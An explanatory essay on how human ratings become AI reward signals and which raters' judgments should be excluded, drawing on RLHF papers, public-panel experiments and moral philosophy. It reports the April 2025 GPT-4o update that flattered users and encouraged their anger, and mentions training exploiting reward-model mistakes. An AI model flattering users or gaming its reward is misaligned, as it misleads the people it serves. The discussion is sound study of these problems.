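# Which human judgments should be kept out of AI training and reward data

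## How human judgments become a training signal

Developers train modern AI systems partly on human judgments. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text from a large body of writing. People then compare its answers, score them, or press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and the developer uses those reactions to change how the model behaves. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ride and delivery platforms similarly feed customers' star ratings into the systems that rank drivers and assign work.

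A rater here is anyone whose judgment becomes training data, whether a paid annotator, a user, a customer or an expert. A source of judgment is a rater, a group of raters or a whole channel, such as the thumbs-up button, that a developer can admit or refuse as a unit. Some sources deserve to be refused, or at least given less weight. Raters may know nothing about the subject, dislike the person they are rating, or fear for their pay, and the training procedure treats their choices the same as everyone else's.

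### From a choice to a reward

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the process into four steps. First, people rank a language model's outputs by a criterion such as harmfulness. If several people judged the same output, the developer combines their rankings. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which output people would rate higher. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

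Besides collecting comparisons, developers train models to copy good answers that people write, usually at an earlier stage. But Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and that qualities like tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to copy.

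In one example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to many different models, someone asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another replied that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, noted that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer, more polite and more cautious. The label records only the preference, not the reason for it, so a reward model trained on thousands of such choices could learn to favor any of these qualities.

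Raters can often say how strongly they prefer an answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows examples of the scales they use. One has five points, running from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Another, from Anthropic's early work, has eight points and no tie. Lambert notes that in that work and others, developers discarded the strength of the preference and trained only on which answer won. The winning answer may still be bad, because raters only have to prefer it to the one beside it.

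So the developer has a pile of choices and needs a number for every answer. The usual bridge is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score $r$ and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. If 75% of raters prefer A, then $1+\exp(-(r_A-r_B)) = 1/0.75 = 4/3$, so $\exp(-(r_A-r_B)) = 1/3$, and the reward gap is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. The scores could be 1.10 and 0, or 101.10 and 100, because, as Lambert explains, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

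Developers fit the reward model by finding scores that make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If 75 raters choose A and 25 choose B, a gap of zero between the two scores gives an average penalty of 0.69. A gap of 3 in A's favor gives 0.80, because the model gave far too low a probability to the 25 choices of B. The lowest average penalty, 0.56, comes from a gap of 1.10. In practice the reward model is a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, so it can score answers that no rater saw. Developers want this because nobody could rate everything a chatbot writes, but it also means that a quirk in the ratings of old answers carries over to new ones.

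In the last step the system writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high scorers more likely. Developers usually add a brake. In the form that Liu and colleagues give, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the system in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model it started from. The second term measures how far the system's habits have moved from the starting point, and $\tau$ sets the price of moving. Without it, the system may drift toward odd answers that exploit mistakes in the reward model. The brake limits how far a bad reward can pull the system, though it holds back a good reward just as much. Some methods, of which Direct Preference Optimization is the best known, skip the separate reward model and adjust the system on the comparisons directly.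 They still depend on the raters in the same way.

All this relies heavily on a simple formula. If 75% of raters prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the score gaps add up to 2.20, and the formula implies that 90% prefer A to C. Real people's preferences may not fit the formula. *Lecture 8*, on the website of Lambert's book, notes that preferences drift while people are labeling, depend on how the question is framed, can be circular, and have many dimensions that the method reduces to one number.

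The 75% can also arise in different ways. Every rater may lean slightly toward A and waver, or three quarters may be firmly for A and one quarter firmly against. Both give a gap of 1.10. For this reason, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares the procedure to a hidden social welfare function, a rule nobody openly chose for weighing some people's wishes against other people's. The survey adds that where preferences differ between groups, raters can have a reason to answer strategically instead of honestly.

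### The channels in use in 2026

Paying people to compare model outputs is still the classic way to collect human judgments. According to Lambert, professional workforces generate the preference data for the most popular language models, usually through specialist vendors. He gives the example of a small contract that costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries and long written instructions. The buyer expects to discard more data from the early batches, because buyer and vendor are still working out what they want.

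Users supply judgments too. A chatbot may show two answers and ask which is better, or put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single answer. Lambert notes that some companies train on these reactions and others only use them to compare models. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI used thumbs ratings as a reward signal in one ChatGPT update, and that it also uses them as one measure when testing a new model on a small group of users before release.

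With expert rubrics and written principles, the human judgment that matters most is made by whoever writes the text, before any answer is graded. For a rubric, an expert such as a physician or lawyer lists what a good answer to a particular question must contain and how many points each item is worth. A language model then marks answers against the list, and the points become the reward. For written principles, the developer describes how the system should behave in general, and people or models grade answers against that description. OpenAI's version is the Model Spec. When OpenAI defines rewards, it considers whether answers agree with the Model Spec, whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

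Customer star ratings differ from the other signals because the customer is usually rating a person. A passenger gives a driver four stars, and the platform's software may use the driver's average rating to decide who gets the next job. If passengers mark a driver down for their accent, that driver may get less work.

Outsiders know very little about how any large developer mixes these channels, and mostly cannot find out whether a particular model learned from frightened annotators or flattered users. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and writes that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Twelve questions cover how a company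 acquires its data, and three of those directly concern human work. They ask where new human-made data comes from, what instructions the workers get, and how the company pays and protects them. The companies averaged 31% on the twelve questions. IBM earned all twelve points, OpenAI earned one, and Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned none. Because the twelve also cover web crawling and licensed text, the average only roughly indicates how secretive companies are about ratings.

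### Illegitimate and inaccurate judgments

Coyne observes that recent work on alignment aims for AI outputs that are legitimate as well as correct. The human judgments used in training should meet the same two standards. A judgment is inaccurate when it misjudges the quality the person was asked about. A source is illegitimate when its judgments should not shape the reward because of how they arise or what they rest on, even if they are accurate.

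For example, four people might rate two answers to the question of whether a patient can safely combine two medicines. Answer A is right and answer B is wrong.

- A nurse reads both answers with care, misremembers how the medicines interact, and picks B. She is sincere and she is wrong.
- A contract worker has heard from his supervisor that anyone who marks down the company's own model will lose shifts. The company's model wrote A, so he picks A. He is right, but he would have picked it anyway.
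- A third rater sees A under a name that she takes to be foreign, thinks less of the answer for that reason, and picks B. She is prejudiced and she is wrong.
- A pharmacist with enough time and nothing riding on the result looks the medicines up and picks A.

The contract worker and the pharmacist give identical labels, as do the nurse and the prejudiced rater, so the labels alone can't distinguish the raters within either pair. Checking raters against an answer key, a common form of quality control, would pass the worker and fail the nurse in this comparison.

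The contract worker's label on this pair is correct, so a developer short of data could use it without harm. But on the next pair, where the company's model is the one that gets the medicines wrong, the same threat produces a wrong label, and the developer has no warning. Long-run accuracy is therefore one reason to exclude his labels. Another reason depends on the rater's role. Raters may be standing in for the designers, reporting a fact, or deciding on the public's behalf. When they are deciding for the public, a coerced choice has no more standing than a coerced vote, whichever option they chose.

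Keeping the two faults apart matters in practice because more data affects them differently. Suppose that careful raters would pick A 75% of the time, and that 40% of the labels come from people who click at random. A then wins 65% of the comparisons (0.6 × 75% plus 0.4 × 50%), and the reward gap shrinks from 1.10 to 0.62. The gap is too small, but A is still ahead, and more labels make its lead more certain. Now suppose that the same 40% always pick whichever answer sounds more confident, and that this is B. A wins only 45% of the comparisons, the gap is −0.20, and training pushes the system toward the worse answer. More labels leave A's share at 45% and, if anything, make the problem worse, because the developer knows that misleading share to within about five percentage points with 100 labels and to within half a point with 10,000.

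Real datasets rarely have hundreds of labels for one pair, so most of the averaging happens across pairs. Random labeling errors on different pairs largely cancel, but a preference for some visible feature of the text does not, because it recurs across the pairs the reward model is trained on. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Lambert adds length, formatting and the opening words of an answer as sources of bias, and writes that such biases can easily pass into the final model.

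Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025. The company updated GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, and among other changes added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers. This was an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, so nobody can say how much the ratings contributed. The small group of users who tried the new version before launch seemed to like it, so asking more people of the same kind would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same mistake.

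Inaccurate does not always mean random, of course. Sincere raters can share a popular misconception, and one rater's private grudge may vanish in a large enough crowd. But threats, pay schemes and common prejudices tend to act on many raters at once and in the same direction, so illegitimate sources are a likely place to find the errors that more data will not remove. A developer who wants to catch them has to look past the label to the person and the circumstances that produced it. There are six things to test:

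1. Competence: does the rater hold a view on the question at all, and know enough for that view to be worth having?
2. Prejudice: would the rating change if nothing changed except some feature of the person or text that has no bearing on quality?
3. Pressure: could the rater have answered differently without losing pay, work or safety?
4. Stake: does the rater gain or lose by how the rating comes out?
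5. Influence by the model: did the AI system under judgment help to form the opinion that the rater now gives of it?
6. Accountability: can anyone trace the judgment to a person who has to answer for it?

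## Deciding whose judgment is wanted and in what role

A developer can't run any of these six tests until it has decided what the rater's job is. Suppose a rater disagrees with the developer's staff about whether an answer is harmful. She is doing her job badly if the developer hired her to apply its policy, but if it wanted to learn what people outside the company think, her disagreement is useful and removing her would discard that information. Coyne sorts these jobs into three roles, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

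### Extension, evidence and authority

In the extension role, raters stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to grade everything themselves. A rater should answer as the designers would. If the designers think her answer is wrong, they have no reason to keep it, because the goal is to match their judgment.

In the evidence role, a rater's judgment can give the designers a reason to change their minds. It may be evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose of a medicine is safe, or about what a community thinks, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. A rater needs medical knowledge to judge the dose, but she can help show what the community thinks if she either has a good sense of other people's views or belongs to a representative sample of the community.

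In the authority role, raters decide the matter. Their decision gives the designers a reason to act because of who the raters are, even if they are wrong, whereas evidence gives the designers a reason to believe something. A lone rater has no such authority, but Coyne thinks a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative selection of the public and the designers agree to be bound by its decision. One objection is that the company hires the raters, writes the questions and can end the exercise whenever it likes. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then leave them alone. The comparison seems generous to companies, because a law usually protects an independent agency, and nothing comparable protects a panel of raters whose answer the company dislikes.

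The roles call for different raters, questions, checks and ways of combining the results:

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' labels or with each other | One verdict per item, with disagreement as noise |
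| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Compare raters with each other | Usually one verdict per item |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Avoid tests of agreement | Keep the percentage on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Avoid tests of agreement | A rule that needs a moral defense, with majority rule as the usual starting point |

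The case for a single verdict on factual questions rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. If 11 raters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, so adding raters who know too little can make the verdict much less accurate. When the question is what a community thinks, the answer is the percentage of people who hold each view. If 40% of people consider a word offensive, labeling it "not offensive" discards most of that information.

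Coyne calls the roles of authority and extension inconsistent, because screening raters for agreement with the designers, and overruling them when they disagree, removes the independence that authority requires. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because they give raters two standards to follow. The two standards match only when the designer wants whatever the facts support or whatever the community believes. Authority and evidence combine most easily. Coyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund, who compares political representatives to a jury. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are randomly selected.

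When instructions are vague, raters may take on different roles without anyone intending it. If they are told only to pick the more harmless answer, one may apply what she thinks is company policy, another his own conscience, and a third her guess about public opinion. Coyne suspects that this partly explains why raters so often disagree. His explanation is plausible, but he offers no experiment to support it and calls for studies of how instructions change the way raters approach the task.

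### When disagreement is a reason to remove a rater

Suppose a company asks a representative panel of 100 people whether its chatbot should refuse a certain kind of request. Sixty say it should refuse and 40 say it should answer. The designers would prefer that it answer. Before counting the votes, they give everyone some test questions, compare the replies with their own, and drop the people who differ too much. This removes half of the 60 and none of the 40. The panel now favors answering by 40 to 30, a 57% majority.

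If the panel's job was to extend the designers' view, the screen worked, because the remaining judgments are closer to that view than the original set was. If the panel was meant to have authority to decide for the public, the designers have replaced the public's decision with their own. Coyne calls this kind of design self-defeating. A company that advertises the result as the public's choice also misleads outsiders, because it makes the public appear partly responsible for any harm. This is close to what philosophers call agency laundering.

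When people's judgments count because they have authority over the question, a developer can still discard duplicate entries, bots' answers, and the clicks of someone who never read the question, because these reasons don't depend on which side the person took. When the judgments are used as evidence about a fact, the developer can also remove raters who fail a test of relevant knowledge, provided the answer key is based on a better source than the designers' opinion. A pharmacology reference can supply the key for drug doses, but no such key exists for whether a joke is in bad taste.

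### Two pipelines from 2022

InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, is the clearest case of researchers extending their own judgment through labelers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that they were aligning the model partly to their own preferences, and through those to OpenAI's. They wrote the labeling instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers' labels on each task. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded out of seven, with a soft cutoff of six.

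The team told contractors to put helpfulness first for the training data, then truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluation. A good contractor might therefore prefer one answer in the first phase and its rival in the second without changing her mind about anything. That makes sense if she is applying someone else's priorities, but it would be very odd if she were exercising her own authority.

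Screening raters for agreement with the researchers suits this role, though it's hard to tell how much it achieved. The screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same vendors, who took no screening test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time and also preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older GPT-3. The unscreened group might still have agreed less with the researchers. But the researchers may have disagreed among themselves too. In an earlier project on summarizing text, researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. That task was different, so the comparison is loose, but designers who disagree that often can't expect raters to reproduce their view much more reliably.

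Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), largely letting crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" mean. Workers chatted with a model and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers favored workers who wrote varied and sophisticated messages, guessing that these workers would also be better judges. They banned a few workers for very poor work but did not filter anyone by agreement. Afterward, they found that workers and researchers agreed about 63% of the time.

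For extension, 63% would be a bad result, since flipping a coin gives 50%. Coyne reads this pipeline as using raters for evidence, which makes the figure ambiguous, because the workers may have noticed things the researchers missed or may have been careless. There is some sign of carelessness about factual accuracy. The instructions told workers that lying isn't helpful, yet they often preferred replies with broken web links, and the researchers hadn't expected them to check many facts. So these ratings were probably much better evidence of whether a reply was pleasant and useful than of whether it was true.

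Bai and colleagues also hoped for diverse data and the wisdom of crowds. But when they chose which workers to keep, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data, so the habits those people shared would have had a large effect on the reward.

### Asking a public to write the rules

In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's version of training on written principles, a language model compares the answers, and the developer's own staff usually choose the principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) instead asked 1,002 US adults, a sample chosen to represent the country by age, gender, income and geography, to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

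To choose among them, the researchers first used software to sort participants into two opinion groups, A and B, by how they had voted. They then scored each statement $s$ by multiplying the estimated rates of agreement in the two groups:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid A, s) \times P(\text{agree} \mid B, s)$$

The effective cutoff for a statement's group-aware consensus (GAC) score was 0.723. Because group A was nearly twice the size of group B, a statement supported by 95% of A and 60% of B would have had the support of about 83% of participants, but it would have scored 0.57 and failed. A statement with 86% support in each group would have scored 0.74 and passed.

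*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, though it was considerably stricter than a simple majority. A statement needed at least 72.3% support in each group to pass, so either group could block it. But a small minority that votes like everyone else on most questions never becomes its own group, so it has no veto on the few questions where it differs, even if those matter greatly to it.

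The public's principles overlapped by roughly half with those Anthropic was already using, and put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their principles. They performed about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but the model with the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a stereotyping test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's principles explained at length why it was real, while the other refused to answer.

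Those results concern the quality of the principles. Whether the principles had any authority depends on the procedure, and the designers kept a lot of control over it. They excluded people who hadn't read about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public. Such a filter is reasonable if the aim is to learn what informed people think, but it is harder to defend if the aim is to let the public decide, because the people left out will live with AI systems too.

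Huang and colleagues also limited the public's principles to 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's version, and left the model to handle conflicts between principles. Both models learned helpfulness from the same existing human ratings, so the panel influenced only part of the training.

OpenAI ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions, and later consulted a panel of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. *Collective alignment* (2025) explains that each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four answers to each and gave reasons. A language model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and on average participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience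 and conspiracy theories.

Researchers and language models turned these disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, then adopted some, deferred some and set others aside. It says it weighed participants' preferences against its safety policy, practical limits and risks that the survey couldn't reveal, such as the chance that a more permissive rule would enable mass manipulation.

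In Coyne's scheme, these participants supplied evidence about public preferences but had no authority, since OpenAI never agreed to be bound by their judgments. OpenAI had some reason not to agree, because participants judged each prompt in isolation and didn't have to consider, for example, how a rule that permits erotica might affect children. But OpenAI acknowledges that it never checked its final proposals with the participants. And the model that applied the Spec had been trained on data related to human preferences, so some of the 80% agreement may reflect that training more than the Spec.

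More recently, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset also from OpenAI, tried to record why people prefer an answer. It pairs contested prompts with explicit criteria drawn from a crowd, and scores based on those criteria predicted rankings outside the data used to build them. Reasons could help a developer see which role raters thought they had, such as reporting on a fact when they mark an answer down because it is false, or trying to make a rule when they say a chatbot shouldn't discuss the subject at all.

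### Whose preferences should count

Designers have a real claim to make the decisions. They own the product, their reputation depends on how it talks, and if they decide, it is clear whom to blame. But Coyne notes that their control risks elitism and paternalism, since it gives an arbitrary few power over a widely used system. Ouyang and colleagues, who trained InstructGPT, wrote that they were not claiming that researchers, hired labelers or customers were the right source of preferences.

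Users know what they wanted when they asked a question, which InstructGPT's contractors often had to guess. But the paying customer may want something different from the user. A company that builds an app on a language model, for example, may want people to spend as long as possible on it, which may be bad for them. Many people affected by an answer also never see it. If a landlord uses a chatbot to write an eviction letter, only the landlord can rate the answer, even though it affects the tenant.

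Larger samples of users don't solve this. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic interviewed people in 159 countries and 70 languages, but all of them used its chatbot, Claude. In *Who is the public?*, Dai (2026) describes poll results, presented at a workshop she ran, in which AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A developer that treated its users as the public would wrongly conclude that the public is generally positive about AI.

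Paid study participants are also a biased sample. Dai observes that a typical academic study pays up to $10 an hour, below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and that the workshop's attendees couldn't say how this affects who takes part. Even a panel that matches the population on age and income includes only people willing to answer questions for that pay.

If a developer does want the public's preferences, it must decide how to combine them. In 2024 Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued that social choice theory, the study of rules for turning many people's preferences into one decision, should guide this step. A main worry behind such work is that training will ignore minorities. Suppose that 70% of raters want blunt answers and 30% want gentle ones. A reward model that gives each answer a single score will favor bluntness, and a system trained hard to maximize that score may be blunt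 with everyone. Possible responses include group-aware consensus and jury learning, which lets a developer choose which groups' labels count and in what proportion. Coyne warns that no such rule is enough on its own. If the company has already dropped the people who wanted gentle answers because they disagreed with its staff, their views won't be counted under any rule.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong starting point. In their view, people build preferences out of reasons and values, preferences change over time and between contexts, and adding them up may not show what is good for people or acceptable to them. They propose that an AI system should instead follow the norms of its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people with a stake in the system should negotiate those norms.

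In practice, developers would ask raters which answer a good assistant would give, rather than which one they prefer. A rater may enjoy a flattering answer and still think that a good assistant wouldn't have given it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize current methods for treating these preferences and judgments as the same thing. Their proposal seems right for many everyday ratings, but it doesn't settle whose judgment counts. Somebody has to say what a good assistant does, and a negotiation among everyone with a stake needs a way to choose who represents them.

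Some philosophers doubt that the public should have this power at all. Johannes Himmelreich's *Against "democratizing AI"* (2023) is a prominent example. One worry is that if a panel votes for a rule and someone gets hurt, the company can blame the panel, whose members nobody can sue or vote out. Another is that elected governments already represent the public and have a far better claim to do so than 1,000 survey respondents.

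A defender of public panels can answer both points. The law could hold a company liable for harm even when the company follows a panel's rule. And without a panel, the company's staff, rather than a legislature, would decide how a chatbot handles a loaded political question, so panels should be compared with staff. This reply works best for questions that affect many people and that facts can't settle, so it doesn't justify a public vote on factual matters such as drug interactions.

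### Matching the role to the question

Coyne recommends choosing the role of human judgment by asking what would make an answer right. The correct dose of a medicine doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so a developer checking whether a chatbot has stated it correctly should seek evidence from people who know. A community's views determine whether it is offensive to repeat certain words from popular songs, so the developer should sample that community. There is no correct answer to whether the chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and the choice matters mostly to the company and its customers. The designers can make that choice and have raters apply their view to new cases, perhaps with some evidence about what customers like.

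His example for authority is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. He grants that the question has a factual answer, but thinks refusing to give it raises questions of democratic legitimacy. This is the least convincing of his recommendations. A representative panel could vote to withhold a plain fact, and anyone who sincerely asked would be worse off. It would be better to leave the fact to people who can check it and ask the public how chatbots should behave when a user wants an opinion about politics.

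Coyne advises developers to break ratings into separate qualities and collect each in its own way, because even "helpfulness" covers several things, including correctness and length. For a chatbot that answers questions about combining medicines, pharmacists could check the facts, contractors could apply the company's style guide, and a public panel could decide whether the chatbot should give such advice without telling people to see a doctor. The company could drop a pharmacist who fails a pharmacology test or a contractor who ignores the style guide, but it could not drop a panel member for wanting the chatbot to refer people to a doctor.

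Separate ratings cost more, and the developer must decide how much weight to give each one when, say, the safest answer is also the least helpful. Coyne points out that a single overall rating involves the same choice but makes it less visible. He suggests applying the three roles to the weights too. The designers could set them, raters could supply evidence about them, or a representative group could decide them.

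## Standards for setting a judgment aside

Even a well-chosen panel will include people who answer out of fear, spite or boredom, and their choices count in training like any others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note more generally that expected utility theory, the standard account of consistent choice under uncertainty, does not specify which preferences are acceptable.

Moral philosophers faced this problem long before machine learning, because many of their theories also start from what people judge or want. They give three kinds of reasons for setting a judgment aside. The person may have formed it badly, as when a passenger taps one star just to clear the rating screen. Its content may be objectionable, as when a passenger wants a driver to lose work because of her race. Or the person may lack the standing to give it, as when someone rates a driver he has never ridden with.

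### How the person formed the judgment

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), the philosopher John Rawls hoped to discover principles of justice by studying the verdicts people already reach when interests conflict. He wanted principles that would reproduce those verdicts, case by case, when deliberately applied. He remarked that nobody would have much confidence in principles that happened to fit the judgments of people under duress, so he first chose the judges and then chose among their judgments. Fitting a reward model to ratings is a similar exercise, and Rawls's remark applies to it too.

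His competent judge needs only normal intelligence. She knows as much about the world as one can expect of an average person, as well as the particular facts of the case. She follows evidence, looks for reasons on both sides, stays willing to change her mind, and tries to allow for her own biases. She can also imagine what each interest means to the person who has it, instead of judging everything by her own tastes.

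Competent people still judge badly when they are frightened or rushed. Rawls therefore accepted only "considered" judgments, which meet seven further conditions. Each of them would exclude some ratings:

| Rawls's condition | A rating that fails it |
|---|---|
| The judge is safe from the foreseeable consequences of the verdict | A worker prefers his employer's model because he fears losing shifts |
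| The judge doesn't stand to gain personally | A driver rates a competitor |
| The case is a real conflict of interests, and preferably an ordinary one | A rater rules on an invented dilemma about a future technology |
| The judge has looked into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a chance to speak | A customer blames a courier for a delay without hearing that the road was closed |
| The judge feels sure | A rater guesses because the form has no "unsure" button |
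| Competent judges decide similar cases the same way at other times and places | Raters split evenly, and differently each week |
| The judge doesn't reach the verdict by consciously applying ethical principles | A rater looks up the company's written policy on harm and follows it |

The conditions on fear, gain and facts suit most rating tasks, although people affected by a decision may be entitled to a say in it even if they stand to gain. Fear and gain matter to Rawls because they make the judge weigh one of her own interests alongside everyone else's. A contract worker who picks a medical answer to keep his shifts therefore fails Rawls's standard even if his answer is correct.

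The last two conditions suit only some roles. Rawls excluded judgments that people reach by consciously applying principles, because he wanted to test principles against people's judgments and including these would have made the test circular. But a rater who extends the designers' view is supposed to apply their policy. Rawls also thought it unreasonable to trust a judgment when competent people disagree about it. That standard makes sense when raters are judging a fact, but not when they are being surveyed about what their community finds offensive.

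The economist John Harsanyi set a more demanding standard in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), where he held that only people's true preferences should count. True preferences are the ones a person would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a fit state to choose. Harsanyi distinguished these from manifest preferences, which are the ones people's behavior shows, including those that come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion.

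In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it works better than medicine A. If Ron knew the facts, he would ask for A, so Harsanyi counts A as Ron's informed preference. By the same reasoning, Ron's thumbs-up for a chatbot that recommended B shouldn't count in B's favor. Harsanyi also sets aside "spurious" preferences, such as compulsions and tastes that people talk themselves into because they seem sophisticated.

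Replacing what users say they want with what they would want if they were wiser looks paternalistic, and a developer allowed to do this can justify almost anything. John Stuart Mill held that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to interfere with his freedom, and *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) quotes him as the classic source of the liberal view. Harsanyi replies that the person's own preferences remain the final test. Whether an addict would be better off without a drug depends on what the addict concludes after careful thought, and a dying patient may reasonably decide to keep taking addictive painkillers.

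Whether a company should ignore a rating also depends on whose answers the rating changes. If a user's thumbs-up for flattery only changes the answers she gets herself, a company that ignores it is overruling her about her own life. But the company can ignore it to protect other people if it helps train a model that millions use.

Nobody can observe an informed preference. Harsanyi calls it a theoretical construct, and whoever constructs it has a lot of freedom. This is especially true of adaptive preferences, which people have lowered to fit poor options and which more facts may not change. The informed-preference standard is safest when a developer can name the fact that the rater lacked. If raters liked an answer with a broken link, the developer can tell them that the link is broken and ask again. A developer that only suspects people would dislike flattery if they thought about it more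 should test that hypothesis before changing their ratings.

### What the judgment contains

A judgment can pass all of these tests and still be vicious. Harsanyi accepted that a wish to hurt someone may well be a true preference, which no amount of information would remove. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that merely knowing a minority is present upsets them. Utilitarians judge a policy by the total satisfaction it produces, so they might have to favor removing the minority if it is small and the prejudice is strong.

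In *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, Hare defended utilitarianism by setting highly unusual cases aside, and thought it obvious that no real Nazi's desires were strong enough to outweigh the suffering of his victims. Chang replies that numbers can make up for weak desires. If each hostile person gains 1 unit of satisfaction from expelling a man who loses 1,000, then 1,001 hostile people are enough to outweigh his loss. Counting their satisfaction at a tenth of its strength only means that 10,001 are needed, so Chang wants to exclude such preferences entirely. The problem is realistic for a chatbot with a huge audience, since a joke that slightly amuses most raters can beat its rival however badly it hurts the few people it is about.

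Harsanyi's solution was to leave sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of the calculation. Whether a utilitarian is entitled to do so is less clear. Elsewhere in the same essay, he relies on a theorem that makes social welfare a weighted sum of everyone's satisfaction:

$$W = \sum_i a_i U_i, \qquad a_i > 0$$

Here $U_i$ measures how well an outcome satisfies person $i$'s preferences, and $a_i$ is the weight on that person. The theorem assumes that an outcome is better if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. Suppose a user wants a chatbot to mock a dead rival, and nobody else cares. Under this assumption the mockery is an improvement, yet Harsanyi's exclusion gives the user's wish no weight. Harsanyi can keep both the assumption and the exclusion only by removing malice from $U_i$ before summing, so the reason for removing it has to come from outside the theorem.

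He finds that reason in the motive for being a utilitarian. He argues that moral duties to other people rest on goodwill, and that goodwill toward one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. This is persuasive to someone who became a utilitarian out of benevolence, but for someone who simply thinks that the more preferences people satisfy the better, the appeal to goodwill is an extra principle. Chang, who supports exclusions of this kind, concedes that the resulting theory is no longer strictly utilitarian, because the source of satisfaction now matters as well as the amount.

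Harsanyi listed examples of antisocial preferences but gave no test for recognizing them. For developers, that is a more serious concern than doing without the label. In a footnote, he wrote that a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate would be a major step forward.

Chang examines at length a test that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). The test separates personal preferences, which are about what the person holding them gets, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. Dworkin argued that only personal preferences should count, because counting external ones is a form of double counting.

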